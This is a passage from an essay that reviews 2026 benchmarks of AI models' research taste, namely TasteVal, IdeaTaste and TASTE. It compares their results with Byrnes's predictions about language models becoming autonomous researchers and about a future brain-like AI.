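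*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) directly measured how well 20 models choose experiments and interpret the results, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran every model's experiments, so differences in coding skill didn't affect the comparison. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human expert's score on each problem with 2.3 times less computation on average, though the true advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times. The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the experts did.

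This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But Jaffe and Sherburn found no such change in the models' final scores from the same experiments, where performance kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Over a year, the faster rate would multiply efficiency by 16, and the slower one would multiply performance by about 1.8. Efficiency is relevant to forecasting where researchers are limited mainly by computing power for experiments.

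Models seem worse at deciding what to work on, which *TasteVal* doesn't measure. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues had models write over 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. Proposals scored higher if people had also had the idea, so a good original proposal could score poorly. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a test from Anthropic in which models see 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and predict which of each pair experienced researchers would prefer. The best model scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for other researchers. These results fit Byrnes's view that AI will find capability research easier than alignment research, although the tests are too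 different for a direct comparison.

Together, the results of 2026 weaken Byrnes's claims about language models most. He predicted that they would not become autonomous researchers, and that superintelligence would probably arrive in a world not very different from that of 2025. Both predictions look less likely now. He could still be right that language models will never do everything people can. His example was starting a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

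Byrnes's claims about the undiscovered method remain untested because nobody has built it. Steady progress in language models isn't evidence against a jump in a different kind of AI, and it doesn't show how much computation or further research a brain-like AI would need. If language models do speed up AI research, they may also help somebody find the simple core sooner, if one exists. Byrnes has said he isn't sure he would even care whether people or language models found it, because he worries about what happens afterwards.
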